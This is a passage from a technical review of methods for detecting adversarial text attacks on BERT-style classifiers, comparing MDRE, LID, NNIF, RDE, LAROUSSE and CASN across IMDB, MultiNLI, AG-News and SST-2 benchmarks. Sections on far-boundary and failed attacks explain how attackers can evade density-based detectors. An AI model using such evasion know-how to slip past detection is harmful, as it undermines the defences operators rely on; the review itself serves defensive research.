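$$d_j(x)=\min_{i:\,f(x_i)=f(x)}\lVert h_j(x)-h_j(x_i)\rVert_2$$

4. Feed the four distances to a logistic regression trained on clean and altered texts.

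The labels in step 1 always come from the victim model, which could make the other three models more useful. Suppose an attack makes BERT label a favourable review negative, while RoBERTa still places it among the favourable ones. MDRE then measures the distance in RoBERTa's space to the nearest training review that BERT labels negative, and this distance should be large. It can therefore reflect disagreement between models, a signal that Dong and colleagues used directly.

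Unlike LID, MDRE measures how far a text is from the training data. But it uses only the nearest neighbour, so it cannot distinguish a text in a crowded region from one with a single stray neighbour. LID uses more neighbours but does not use labels.

### Three attacks on two datasets

Liu and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that correctly labelled 92.9% of IMDB reviews and 82.0% of MultiNLI pairs. They attacked texts it labelled correctly and kept the altered versions that changed its answer.

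| Attack | How it works | Maximum changes, IMDB | Maximum changes, MultiNLI | Altered texts, IMDB | Altered texts, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Swaps, drops, adds or mistypes letters inside random words | 256 | 128 | 12,299 | 7,028 |
| Word | Searches for synonyms with a genetic algorithm | 102 | 51 | 9,627 | 3,240 |
| Phrase | Translates the text into other languages and back | no set number | no set number | 6,315 | 4,340 |

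The data included each altered text and its original, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector was trained on a random 80% of the texts and tested on the other 20%. An original and its altered version could be split between the two sets, but a logistic regression with at most 12 inputs has little capacity to exploit this.

The limits on the attacks are loose. A MultiNLI pair has 34 words on average, so 128 edits amount to almost four per word, and the word attack may replace every word. One example of the character attack changes "together" to "tpgthr". High accuracy on such texts is weak evidence that a detector would catch subtler misspellings.

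Each detector was also trained on the same attack it was tested on, whereas an operator may not know which attack to expect. The clean half of the data contained only unaltered originals, with no control like Feinman and colleagues' noisy images, so a detector might learn to recognise any alteration, not just adversarial ones. This is a particular concern for the phrase attack, since machine translation may leave a recognisable style whether or not it changes the label.

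### Accuracy and baselines

The table gives accuracy (%). The language model is a baseline that scores how probable a text's words are.

| Detector | IMDB, character | IMDB, word | IMDB, phrase | MultiNLI, character | MultiNLI, word | MultiNLI, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 50.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| DISP | 89.4 | 77.1 | – | 75.0 | 61.4 | – |
| FGWS | – | 79.6 | – | – | 61.3 | – |
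| LID | 91.4 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 73.3 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| MDRE | 91.9 | 75.6 | 95.1 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

LID averages 76.6% over the six tests and MDRE 77.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that their detectors outperform the baselines everywhere except on MultiNLI's character attack, where DISP scores highest. This holds only if one picks the better detector for each test. On word attacks, MDRE scores below both DISP and FGWS on IMDB, and LID scores below both on MultiNLI, so neither detector alone beats these word-based methods on both datasets.

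The new detectors add most on the phrase attack. Liu and colleagues did not run DISP or FGWS on it, because neither method can handle reworded sentences, so the only competitor was the language model. Its score was the product of the probabilities of all the words, which shrinks as a text gets longer. If every word has a probability of 1%, a text of 20 words scores $10^{-40}$ and one of 200 words scores $10^{-400}$. Differences in length can easily hide the effect of a few odd words. Liu and colleagues noticed that the score depended on length but kept it. Perplexity, which corrects for length, did better than guessing on IMDB in Yoo and colleagues' tests, so a fairer baseline would probably have scored above 50%.

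Liu and colleagues also had to turn DISP, which repairs texts, into a detector. They counted a success on an altered text only if the repair restored the original label. With two labels, this is the same as checking whether the repair changed the label. With MultiNLI's three labels, the test is stricter, because a repair that leads to the third label counts as a miss even though the change would be reason enough to flag the text. DISP's MultiNLI scores may therefore be too low.

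All the detectors did worse on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues used its "mismatched" test texts, which come from different sources than the training texts, so even a clean pair may lie some way from the training data. They acknowledge that this affects both of their detectors. In deployment, a change in what ordinary users write about could therefore cause false alarms.

Three altered MultiNLI pairs that Liu and colleagues discuss show how differently the methods behave:

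- In "It's possible to shopping words in a temporary dictionary", the attack had replaced "store" with "shopping". LID, MDRE and DISP detected this. FGWS did not, because "shopping" occurs 1,153 times in the training data and its threshold for rare words was 92. It replaced the harmless word "buffer" with "pilot" instead.
- In a sentence about profits, the attack changed "declined" to "dipped", which is a good synonym. MDRE detected the change, and so did FGWS, since "dipped" occurs only 45 times. LID and DISP missed it.
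- "I thought further alter can support me improvement even more" contains several replaced words and is the most garbled of the three, but only LID detected it. The other sentence of the pair was ungrammatical even before the attack, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this misled MDRE.

### What the extra models contribute

To see whether four models were necessary, Liu and colleagues also ran MDRE with one model at a time. The table shows accuracy (%).

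| Model | IMDB, character | IMDB, word | IMDB, phrase | MultiNLI, character | MultiNLI, word | MultiNLI, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.4 | 75.4 | 91.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 66.5 | 92.9 | 68.5 | 59.0 | 65.3 |
| XLNet | 72.3 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| BART | 89.5 | 68.6 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 63.7 | 67.4 |
| All four | 91.9 | 75.6 | 95.1 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

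The ensemble beats the best single model by at most 2.4 percentage points and takes about four times the computation. On the MultiNLI word attack, BART alone does slightly better than the four combined. That test used only about 1,300 texts, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a difference of half a point is too small to be meaningful. The main benefit of the ensemble is that the operator does not need to know in advance which model will do best on a given test.

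Liu and colleagues also checked how the four models labelled the altered texts, and the results suggest a much simpler detector. In the word attack on IMDB, RoBERTa correctly labelled 87.1% of the altered reviews. Because there are only two labels, RoBERTa's label must differ from the victim model's whenever RoBERTa is right about an altered review. Flagging every review where the two labels differ would therefore catch 87.1% of the altered reviews.

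Comparing labels would raise false alarms on the originals that RoBERTa gets wrong. RoBERTa mislabelled 4.7% of the 25,000 test reviews, or 1,170. Even if all of these were among the 9,627 originals in the detection test, the false positive rate would be 12% and the accuracy 87.5%. This is better than LID's 84.1% and MDRE's 75.6%, and comparing labels needs no attack examples. On the character attack, the same calculation gives at least 88%, close to the scores of LID and MDRE. On the phrase attack, RoBERTa labelled only 32.2% of the altered reviews correctly, so comparing labels could reach 66% at most, far below MDRE's 95.1%.

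Surprisingly, MDRE benefits little from RoBERTa's resistance to the word attack. With RoBERTa alone, it scored 66.5% on reviews that RoBERTa mostly labelled correctly. One possible reason is that MDRE relies on a single neighbour. Among 20,000 training reviews, a few that BERT labels negative probably lie among the favourable ones in RoBERTa's representations, and a nearest-neighbour search would find exactly those. Averaging the distance over several neighbours might help.

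Even a second BERT, trained in the same way but with a different random seed, correctly labelled 70.0% of IMDB's word-altered reviews, all of which the victim had mislabelled. This suggests that many of these attacks exploited peculiarities of one set of weights, although Liu and colleagues call it a slight increase in accuracy. The second BERT correctly labelled 36.6% of the reviews from the character attack and 18.3% from the phrase attack. The phrase attack fooled all the models most of the time, either because it exploits a weakness they share or because translation sometimes changes what a review says.

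### Is text harder than images?

Liu and colleagues compared LID's average of about 77% on text with results of around 90% on images, and concluded that adversarial text is difficult to detect. The image results came from *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019), which tested LID against six attacks on each of three datasets.

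Those image results are AUCs and the text results are accuracies, so they are not directly comparable. AUC is usually higher. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 90% corresponds to an accuracy of about 82%. In one test by Cohen and colleagues, their detector had an AUC of 82.1% and an accuracy of 77.0%.

The image results also vary a lot with the dataset. LID's average AUC was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on SVHN, but only 69% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Five of the six CIFAR-100 results lay between 51% and 79%. The average over all 18 tests was 85%. LID's 76.6% accuracy on text also corresponds to an AUC of about 85% under the bell-curve conversion.

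The conversion is rough, and the networks and attacks have little in common. The figures fit a difference between easy and hard tasks at least as well as a general gap between images and text. LID averaged 89% accuracy on IMDB, where the victim model was right 93% of the time, and 64% on MultiNLI, where the victim model was right 82% of the time.

### A second test and influence functions

Dras, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, tested both detectors again with Tonni in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023). They used the same kind of victim model and the same character and word attacks, but limited the data to about 5,000 altered texts and 5,000 originals. They also tested other detectors, including the voting method of Wang, Xiong and He. The table shows accuracy (%), with an arrow from the 2022 result to the 2023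 one where both exist.

| Detector | IMDB, character | IMDB, word | MultiNLI, character | MultiNLI, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 91.4 → 81.4 | 84.1 → 67.5 | 73.3 → 70.4 | 58.5 → 58.4 |
| MDRE | 91.9 → 84.6 | 75.6 → 70.3 | 70.2 → 68.7 | 63.2 → 62.3 |
| Voting | – | 88.8 | – | 60.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.7 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| NNIF | 100 | 89.9 | 74.5 | 73.5 |

LID lost almost 17 points on IMDB's word attack, the test where it had beaten DISP and FGWS. In the new test FGWS scored 75.5%, ahead of both LID and MDRE. Tonni and Dras attribute MDRE's lower scores to the smaller amount of training data. This fits the results, since the largest drops came on IMDB, where the data shrank most. MultiNLI's word attack had only 3,240 altered texts to begin with, and the scores there hardly changed. But 8,000 texts should be plenty to fit 5 or 13 parameters in a logistic regression, so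 another difference between the experiments may have contributed, such as which training texts the detectors search for neighbours.

The Mahalanobis detector follows Lee and colleagues and, like LID, combines scores from several layers. It was much less accurate with the last layer alone. Its accuracy on IMDB was then 59.7% on the character attack and 53.6% on the word attack, and on MultiNLI it was close to guessing.

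NNIF, short for "nearest neighbor influence functions", did best in three of the four tests of 2023. In the fourth, MultiNLI's character attack, it came just behind the 75.0% that DISP had scored in 2022. Cohen and colleagues invented it for images. An influence function estimates how the classifier's loss $L$ on an input $x$ would change if one training example $z$ had counted slightly more during training:

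$$I(z,x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights $\theta$. A training example is helpful if giving it more weight in training would lower the loss on $x$, and harmful if doing so would raise that loss. Cohen and colleagues found that the most helpful training examples for a clean image were mostly among its nearest neighbours. For an adversarial image, the two sets overlapped much less.

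For text, Tonni and Dras took 6,000 random training texts, selected the 500 most helpful and 500 most harmful for each input, and recorded each one's distance from the input and its rank among the input's neighbours. This gives NNIF's logistic regression 2,000 numbers per text, compared with 12 for LID and 4 for MDRE. NNIF can therefore overfit more easily to one particular attack, and its perfect score on heavily misspelled reviews was measured on the same attack it had trained on.

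An analysis by Tonni and Dras helps explain why neighbours alone work less well. For 1,000 originals and their altered versions, they collected the 100 training texts nearest to each, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, and trained a classifier to tell the original's neighbours from the altered text's. The classifier was right 56% of the time on every dataset and attack, little better than guessing. An altered text therefore seems to keep many of its original's neighbours, or at least to have very similar ones. The neighbours may differ more in the full space, since reducing the vectors to two dimensions discards information. With the most helpful training texts instead of the nearest, the classifier was right 64% to 78% of the time, except on MultiNLI's word attack, where accuracy was again 56%.

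NNIF is too slow for most practical uses. For each new text, it calculates the influence of thousands of training texts, which is why Tonni and Dras limited their data to 10,000 texts. Faster methods calculate influence only for an input's nearest neighbours, so they don't suit NNIF, which needs to compare those neighbours with influential texts from elsewhere in the training data.

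## Density and depth detectors, 2022–2023

Detectors that rely on neighbours search the training texts for every new input. A density model instead summarises each class once and then measures how well a new text fits the summary, as the Mahalanobis distance does for images. In 2022 Yoo and colleagues adapted this approach to transformers and named it robust density estimation (RDE). Unlike LID, MDRE and NNIF, which learn their weights from altered texts, RDE needs no attack examples. Two 2023 detectors replaced the Gaussian model, one with a measure of how central a point is and the other with a trained neural network.

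### Why a plain Gaussian fit fails

Let $z$ be the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's final step turns into a label. The simplest density model treats each class $c$ as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre $\mu_c$ and its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$:

$$p(z\mid c)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\Big)$$

A low density means that few training texts of the class lie near $z$. The usual estimates of $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are averages over all the training texts of the class. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022) gives the number of parameters per class as $d+d(d+1)/2$ for $d$ dimensions, which is about 296,000 for BERT.

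The first difficulty is that the numbers in $z$ are partly redundant. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_c$ are the variances along its main directions, and Yoo and colleagues found some as small as $10^{-12}$. Clean texts hardly vary at all in such a direction. Inverting the matrix divides by the variance, so a deviation of only 0.001 in that direction adds

$$\frac{0.001^2}{10^{-12}} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

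to the squared distance. A deviation of three standard deviations in any direction adds only 9. Errors of 0.001 are realistic: when Yoo and colleagues drew 16,384 points from an artificial 768-dimensional Gaussian, the relative error of the estimated centre was still about that large. Tiny estimation errors can therefore outweigh everything informative in the score.

The second difficulty is outliers. Suppose a class has five training values in one dimension: −1, 0, 0, 1 and 20. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 80.5. A new value of 6 then has a squared score of $(6-4)^2/80.5 \approx 0.05$, which looks normal. The value 0, which is typical of the class, has a score of 0.2, so it looks more suspicious than 6. Without the 20, the mean is 0, the variance is 2/3 and the score for 6 is $36/(2/3) = 54$. Yoo and colleagues saw similar outliers when they plotted BERT's representations of SST-2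 reviews in two dimensions. Some reviews lay far from both classes, and a few lay in the wrong class.

### Robust density estimation

RDE deals with the two difficulties separately:

1. Record $z$ for 8,000 training texts.
2. Use kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) to reduce the 768 numbers to 100.
3. For each class, fit a Gaussian to the most tightly grouped texts and ignore the rest.
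4. Reduce a new text's vector in the same way and compute its density under the Gaussian of the class that the classifier predicted. Flag the text if the density is below a threshold.

Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the others, including those with variances near zero. Kernel PCA does this after a non-linear transformation. Apart from a centring step, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of similarities to the training texts $z_i$:

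$$u_p(z)=\sum_i a_{p,i}\,\exp\!\big(-\gamma\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2\big)$$

The exponential is the same kind of similarity that Feinman and colleagues summed in their kernel density score. Here the weights $a_{p,i}$ differ across coordinates, and the method chooses them to preserve as much variation as possible. The limit of 8,000 is there because comparing every training text with every other takes a lot of memory.

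Step 3 uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), a statistical method from the 1980s. Among all subsets of $h$ texts, it looks for the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the one that fits in the smallest ellipsoid. With the five values above and $h=4$, it would keep −1, 0, 0 and 1. Real data have too many subsets to check, so an iterative procedure finds a good one. By default, RDE keeps $h=(N+101)/2$ of a class's $N$ texts. With 4,000 texts in a class, that is about 2,050, so the method ignores almost half the class. The full fit takes about 25 seconds.

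The next table shows what each step contributes on IMDB, measured as the percentage of adversarial reviews caught at a 10% false positive rate.

| Version | BERT, TextFooler | BERT, PWWS | BERT, BAE | RoBERTa, TextFooler | RoBERTa, PWWS | RoBERTa, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 86.3 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 80.5 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary PCA | 89.5 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 94.7 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
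| Kernel PCA | 96.3 | 86.9 | 92.5 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| Kernel PCA and MCD (RDE) | 96.6 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

On RoBERTa, most of the gain comes from dropping dimensions, which fits the argument about tiny eigenvalues. On BERT, ordinary PCA also removes the tiny eigenvalues but helps by only 2 to 3 points. Most of the gain there comes from the non-linear transformation, so the eigenvalues were probably not BERT's main problem. Ignoring outliers makes little difference on IMDB but matters elsewhere. For example, it raised the detection rate against BAE for RoBERTa on AG-News from 77.8% to 89.3%.

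### The benchmark and its test sets

Yoo and colleagues also released a benchmark of texts altered by the attacks TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted. It covers four datasets (IMDB, AG-News, SST-2 and Yelp) and four victim models. They tested detectors on two of those models, BERT and RoBERTa, using 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. They left out TF-adjusted on SST-2 because it produced too few successful attacks.

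They describe two ways to compose a test set. In Scenario 1, the researcher draws two separate groups of texts, attacks the first and keeps the successful results as the adversarial texts. The second group supplies the clean texts, so the researcher can choose the ratio of adversarial to clean. In Scenario 2, the researcher attacks one group and uses the same group, unaltered, as the clean texts, so the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds.

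The ratio of clean to adversarial texts in the test set hardly affects AUC or the detection rate, but it can change the F1 score a lot. Against BERT on IMDB, the TF-adjusted attack succeeds only 11% of the time, so Scenario 2 has about nine clean reviews for every adversarial one. RDE's AUC was 98.7% in Scenario 1 and 98.6% in Scenario 2, and it caught 98.8% of the attacks in both. Its F1 score fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, because the same false positive rate produces many more false alarms when most texts are clean. F1 scores from papers with different test sets are therefore not comparable.

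### Results at a 10% false positive rate

Yoo and colleagues mainly report Scenario 1. The table shows the share of adversarial texts caught (%) with BERT as the victim model.

| | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, plain Gaussian | 86.3 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 88.3 |
| IMDB, RDE | 96.6 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 98.8 |
| AG-News, plain Gaussian | 77.8 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| AG-News, RDE | 95.8 | 88.7 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
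| Yelp, plain Gaussian | 41.3 | 41.8 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| Yelp, RDE | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| SST-2, plain Gaussian | 33.3 | 23.2 | 32.6 | not tested |
| SST-2, RDE | 66.1 | 54.3 | 48.0 | not tested |

RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS, the detector that looks for rare words, led by 0.1 points. Despite the near-tie in AUC, FGWS caught 79.9% of these attacks and RDE only 54.3%. FGWS also caught slightly more PWWS attacks on IMDB and AG-News.

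The plain fit can be unreliable across models. On Yelp, it caught about 40% of the attacks with BERT but between 86% and 95% with RoBERTa. RDE caught over 90% with both.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested RDE on the same benchmark in *RTD-Guard* and found that it still had an AUC of 94% to 98% on IMDB, AG-News and Yelp. Their own detector, which hides suspicious words and measures how the classifier's confidence changes, had a higher AUC in 11 of the 12 tests. RDE had the higher AUC in the remaining test, against the TF-adjusted attack on IMDB.

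### Where attacks stop

TF-adjusted makes the most careful changes of the four attacks, and the detectors based on rare words and perplexity did poorly against it. But RDE detected a larger share of TF-adjusted's successful examples than of any other attack's on all three datasets where Yoo and colleagues tested it. The point at which attacks stop may explain this.

All four attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which with two labels happens when the probability of the wrong label passes 50%. The review with "impertinent" and "odoriferous", for example, ended up at 56.3%. Most altered texts should therefore land between the two classes, where there are few training texts, and a density model will give them a low density. If so, RDE detects texts that the classifier scores near 50%, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

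This would explain the result for TF-adjusted. Its limits are so strict that it succeeds only 11% of the time on IMDB and 5% on AG-News. Its few successes probably come from texts that were already close to the boundary, and some of these might have looked suspicious before the attack. Neither scenario controls for this, because the clean half isn't limited to the originals of the successful attacks. Liu and colleagues used a stricter test, pairing each altered text with its own original.

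Other detectors also rely on the assumption that altered texts lie close to the boundary. They include Zhu and colleagues' RTD-Guard and the detector in Tuck and Verma's *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which hides important words. An attacker can move a text away from the boundary by continuing to alter it after the label has changed. *ADDMU* (2022) reports that earlier detectors performed poorly against such "far-boundary" attacks, and Yoo and colleagues found that RDE's AUC fell by 3 to 5 points when attacks on IMDB continued in this way.

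Failed attacks are a problem for the same reason, since a text that has kept its label may never have come near the boundary. Yoo and colleagues found that RDE's performance dropped sharply when they included failed BAE and TF-adjusted attacks. The table shows the results Bao and colleagues got when they ran RDE themselves for BERT on AG-News, next to the attack success rates that Yoo and colleagues measured. Bao and colleagues credit Yoo and colleagues for their two scenarios but define them differently, and only their Scenario 1 includes failed attacks.

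| AG-News | Attack's success rate | RDE's AUC, successful attacks only | RDE's AUC, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 81% | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| PWWS | 57% | 93.9% | 85.4% |
| BAE | 14% | 94.9% | 85.0% |
| TF-adjusted | 5% | 93.7% | 67.0% |

The AUC falls most for the attack that fails most often. But on IMDB, the AUC for TF-adjusted falls only from 92.1% to 88.3%, even though that attack usually fails there too. Failed attacks on long reviews can apparently still be detected. Yoo and colleagues add that some failed attempts are almost identical to clean texts, so missing them is weak evidence about the detector's quality.

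These results weaken the argument that a detector also helps against planted texts that don't fool the classifier. On short news items, RDE seems to miss many of these texts.

### Why short texts are harder

RDE caught 96.6% of TextFooler's changes to IMDB reviews but only 66.1% of its changes to the shorter reviews in SST-2. Yoo and colleagues suggest that length causes the gap and leave the problem to future work. Classifier accuracy doesn't explain it, since BERT labels 92.4% of SST-2 reviews correctly and 91.9% of IMDB reviews. The effect of length is not gradual. RDE does about as well on AG-News as on IMDB, even though AG-News items have a median of 44 words, much closer to SST-2's 16 than to IMDB's 161.

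One possible reason is that a few words determine the label of a short review. If an attack replaces the only strong adjective, the result may look like any other short review of the opposite opinion. In a long review, dozens of unchanged sentences still express the original opinion, so the attacked text contains an unusual mixture of opinions.

Where the attack stops may also contribute to the gap between IMDB and SST-2. Each replacement in a long review moves its representation a little, so the attack can stop just past the boundary. In a 16-word review, one replacement can move the text well into the wrong class, so attacks on short texts could resemble far-boundary attacks even though the attacker never intended it. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because deliberately continuing past the boundary lowered RDE's AUC by only 3 to 5 points on IMDB, while the gap between the datasets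 is 8 to 17 points.

Outliers among the clean texts are a third possible explanation, and the only one with direct evidence. When Yoo and colleagues added a step that ignores these outliers, RoBERTa's detection rate on SST-2 rose from 63.2% to 74.1% against TextFooler and from 53.1% to 67.7% against PWWS. On IMDB, the same step raised detection of these attacks by less than half a point. The representations of short reviews are apparently more spread out, so a threshold that leaves 90% of clean reviews unflagged misses more altered ones.

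Several later papers don't test this weakness. Zhu and colleagues used the benchmark without SST-2, and Tuck and Verma also tested only on IMDB, AG-News and Yelp.

### Halfspace-mass depth

Colombo and colleagues based their detector, LAROUSSE, on data depth because they wanted a score that needs neither a Gaussian nor an inverted covariance matrix. Data depth is a family of measures of how central a point is within a dataset. In one dimension, the median is the deepest point and the extremes are the shallowest.

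The classic version, halfspace depth, is the smallest share of the data that any flat plane through the point $x$ leaves on one side. *Anomaly detection using data depth* points out that the time needed to compute this depth exactly grows extremely fast with the number of dimensions, and that the depth is zero for every point outside the data's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. In 768 dimensions, nearly all new texts, clean or altered, probably lie outside the hull, so the score could not distinguish altered texts from clean ones.

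Halfspace-mass depth replaces the smallest share with an average. A halfspace $H$ is everything on one side of a plane. If $Q$ is a way of choosing random halfspaces that contain $x$, and $P(H)$ is the share of the data inside $H$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{HM}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{H\sim Q}\big[P(H)\big].$$

This example splits the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the four midpoints between them. The last two columns show the share of points on the same side as the value in question.

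| Split at | Share below | Share above | Same side as 3 | Same side as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The central value 3 has a depth of 0.7, and the extreme value 5 has a depth of 0.5. A value of 100 would also have a depth of 0.5, since it falls on the same side of every split as 5. Depth therefore shows that a text is at or beyond the edge of its class, but gives little indication of how far beyond. This may not matter much for attacks that stop near the boundary.

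With 768 dimensions there are infinitely many possible splits, so LAROUSSE uses a random sample. For each class, it prepares 10,000 splits:

1. Draw 32 training texts of the class at random.
2. Choose a random direction and project the 32 vectors onto it, which turns each of them into a single number.
3. Choose a random cut-off in the middle half of the range of these numbers.
4. Store the direction, the cut-off and the share of the 32 texts on each side.

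To score a new text, LAROUSSE takes the splits for the predicted class, projects the text's last-layer vector onto each direction and looks up the share on the text's side of the cut-off. The average of the 10,000 shares is the depth, and a low depth marks the text as suspicious. This takes about 7.7 million multiplications, far fewer than one run of BERT requires. The score changes in jumps, so an attacker can't use its gradient. Colombo and colleagues present this as a security advantage.

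### Nine attacks and a weaker baseline

Colombo and colleagues built a benchmark called STAKEOUT to test LAROUSSE. It includes three of Yoo and colleagues' datasets (IMDB, AG-News and SST-2), their four attacks, and five new attacks. Three of the new attacks alter characters, including DeepWordBug and the typing errors of Pruthi and colleagues, and the other two replace words. The test sets follow Scenario 1, and the results are averages over ten random selections of texts.

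The table compares two scores, each computed once from the last layer's vector and once from the logits. The false positive rates (FPR) are for a threshold that catches 90% of the adversarial texts.

| Score | AUC, BERT | FPR, BERT | AUC, RoBERTa | FPR, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 88.8% | 49.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis, output scores | 90.1% | 32.3% | 90.0% | 31.9% |
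| Depth, last layer (LAROUSSE) | 92.0% | 32.1% | 93.4% | 29.0% |
| Depth, output scores | 91.9% | 35.8% | 92.8% | 32.1% |

On the same layer, depth clearly outperforms the Mahalanobis distance. But on BERT, LAROUSSE's false positive rate is only 0.2 points lower than that of the Mahalanobis distance computed on the output scores. This difference is negligible because both rates have a standard deviation of about 24 points across datasets, attacks and selections. The output scores are only two numbers for a film review and four for a news item. If they work almost as well as the layer's 768 numbers, much of what these detectors pick up is probably the classifier's uncertainty, as the point where the attacks stop would suggest.

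Colombo and colleagues describe their Mahalanobis baseline as the detector of Yoo and colleagues and conclude that LAROUSSE improves on the state of the art. However, their formula for the baseline uses the ordinary mean and covariance of each class, and they do not mention kernel PCA or outlier removal. The published results also suggest that the baseline is closer to the plain Gaussian than to RDE. The next table gives AUC (%) averaged over IMDB, AG-News and SST-2 for the plain Gaussian and RDE in Yoo and colleagues' tests, and for the Mahalanobis baseline and LAROUSSE on STAKEOUT.

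| | BERT, TextFooler | BERT, PWWS | BERT, BAE | RoBERTa, PWWS | RoBERTa, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian (Yoo and colleagues) | 89.3 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| Mahalanobis baseline (Colombo and colleagues) | 89.8 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| RDE (Yoo and colleagues) | 94.1 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| LAROUSSE (Colombo and colleagues) | 93.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

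The baseline matches the plain Gaussian to within half a point, so it almost certainly lacks RDE's robust steps. RDE itself scores slightly higher than LAROUSSE in all five columns. The two teams drew different samples, so these small differences don't prove that RDE is better, but they also don't support the claim that LAROUSSE surpassed it.

LAROUSSE's advantage over the plain fit also depends on the dataset. Averaged over both models, using depth on the last layer instead of the plain fit cut the false positive rate from 71.3% to 42.8% on SST-2 and from 30.5% to 14.5% on IMDB. On AG-News, depth was slightly worse than the plain fit (39.8% against 37.2%), and the Mahalanobis distance on the output scores was much better than both, at 23.9%. Short texts remained the hardest for LAROUSSE.

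Detection results varied widely across the larger set of attacks. To catch 90% of the attacks on BERT, LAROUSSE flagged 7.9% of clean texts for TF-adjusted and 68.9% for the typing errors of Pruthi and colleagues. Colombo and colleagues conclude that attacks on words are harder to detect than attacks on characters, but their figures for BERT suggest the opposite. The average false positive rate was about 31% for the six attacks on words and 50% for the three on characters. Yoo and colleagues had also found typing errors harder for RDE to detect, with an AUC of 91.0% on IMDB, compared with 97.7% for TextFooler.

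Against the DeepWordBug attack, LAROUSSE had a higher AUC than a language model's probability score (91.6% against 85.5%). But at a detection rate of 90%, LAROUSSE flagged 48.8% of clean texts, compared with 38.8% for the language model, so one measure is not enough to compare the detectors. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of score. They also warn that results depend on which clean texts are chosen. On IMDB, the false positive rate for some attacks varied by more than 30 points between random selections.

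### Score networks

Bao and colleagues designed the remaining detector, the class-aware score network (CASN), around a limit of density estimation. They point to theoretical work suggesting that adversarial examples lie close to the clean data. If so, the densities of clean and altered texts overlap, and the overlap grows as attacks improve. CASN estimates the direction in which density rises fastest, rather than the density at a point, and measures how far following that direction moves a text.

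In this context, "score" means the gradient of the logarithm of the density, $\nabla_h \log p(h)$. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient at $x$ is $-x$. It points towards the centre and is stronger further out, at −0.5 for $x=0.5$ and −3 for $x=3$. For text representations nobody knows the density, but a network can learn the gradient from noise. Bao and colleagues take the representation $h$ of a clean text, shrink it slightly and add Gaussian noise, which gives $\tilde h$. They then train a network $s_\theta$ to point back to where it came from:

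$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left\lVert s_\theta(\tilde h,\alpha)+\frac{\tilde h-\sqrt{\alpha}\,h}{1-\alpha}\right\rVert^2$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise, from almost none ($\alpha$ near 1) to pure noise ($\alpha$ near 0), and training covers 1,000 levels. Image generators that turn noise into pictures are trained in much the same way.

A second training objective makes the network "class-aware". It pushes the network's outputs for different classes apart, so that a text moves towards one class rather than between several. The network can't take the classifier's label as an input, because that label is wrong for an altered text. Without this objective, the AUC in one set of tests fell from 96.9% to 22.7% on AG-News and from 97.3% to 71.0% on SST-2.

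To test a new text, CASN treats its representation as if it contained noise and removes that noise in 90 or 120 small steps. After each step, it measures the cosine similarity between the current representation and the starting one. A clean text's representation should barely change, so a low total similarity marks the text as suspicious.

The table gives AUC (%) for BERT and includes failed attacks. The figures for RDE come from Bao and colleagues' own run.

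| | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, RDE | 88.5 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 77.1 |
| SST-2, CASN | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 89.1 |
| IMDB, RDE | 90.1 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.3 |
| IMDB, CASN | 99.8 | 96.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
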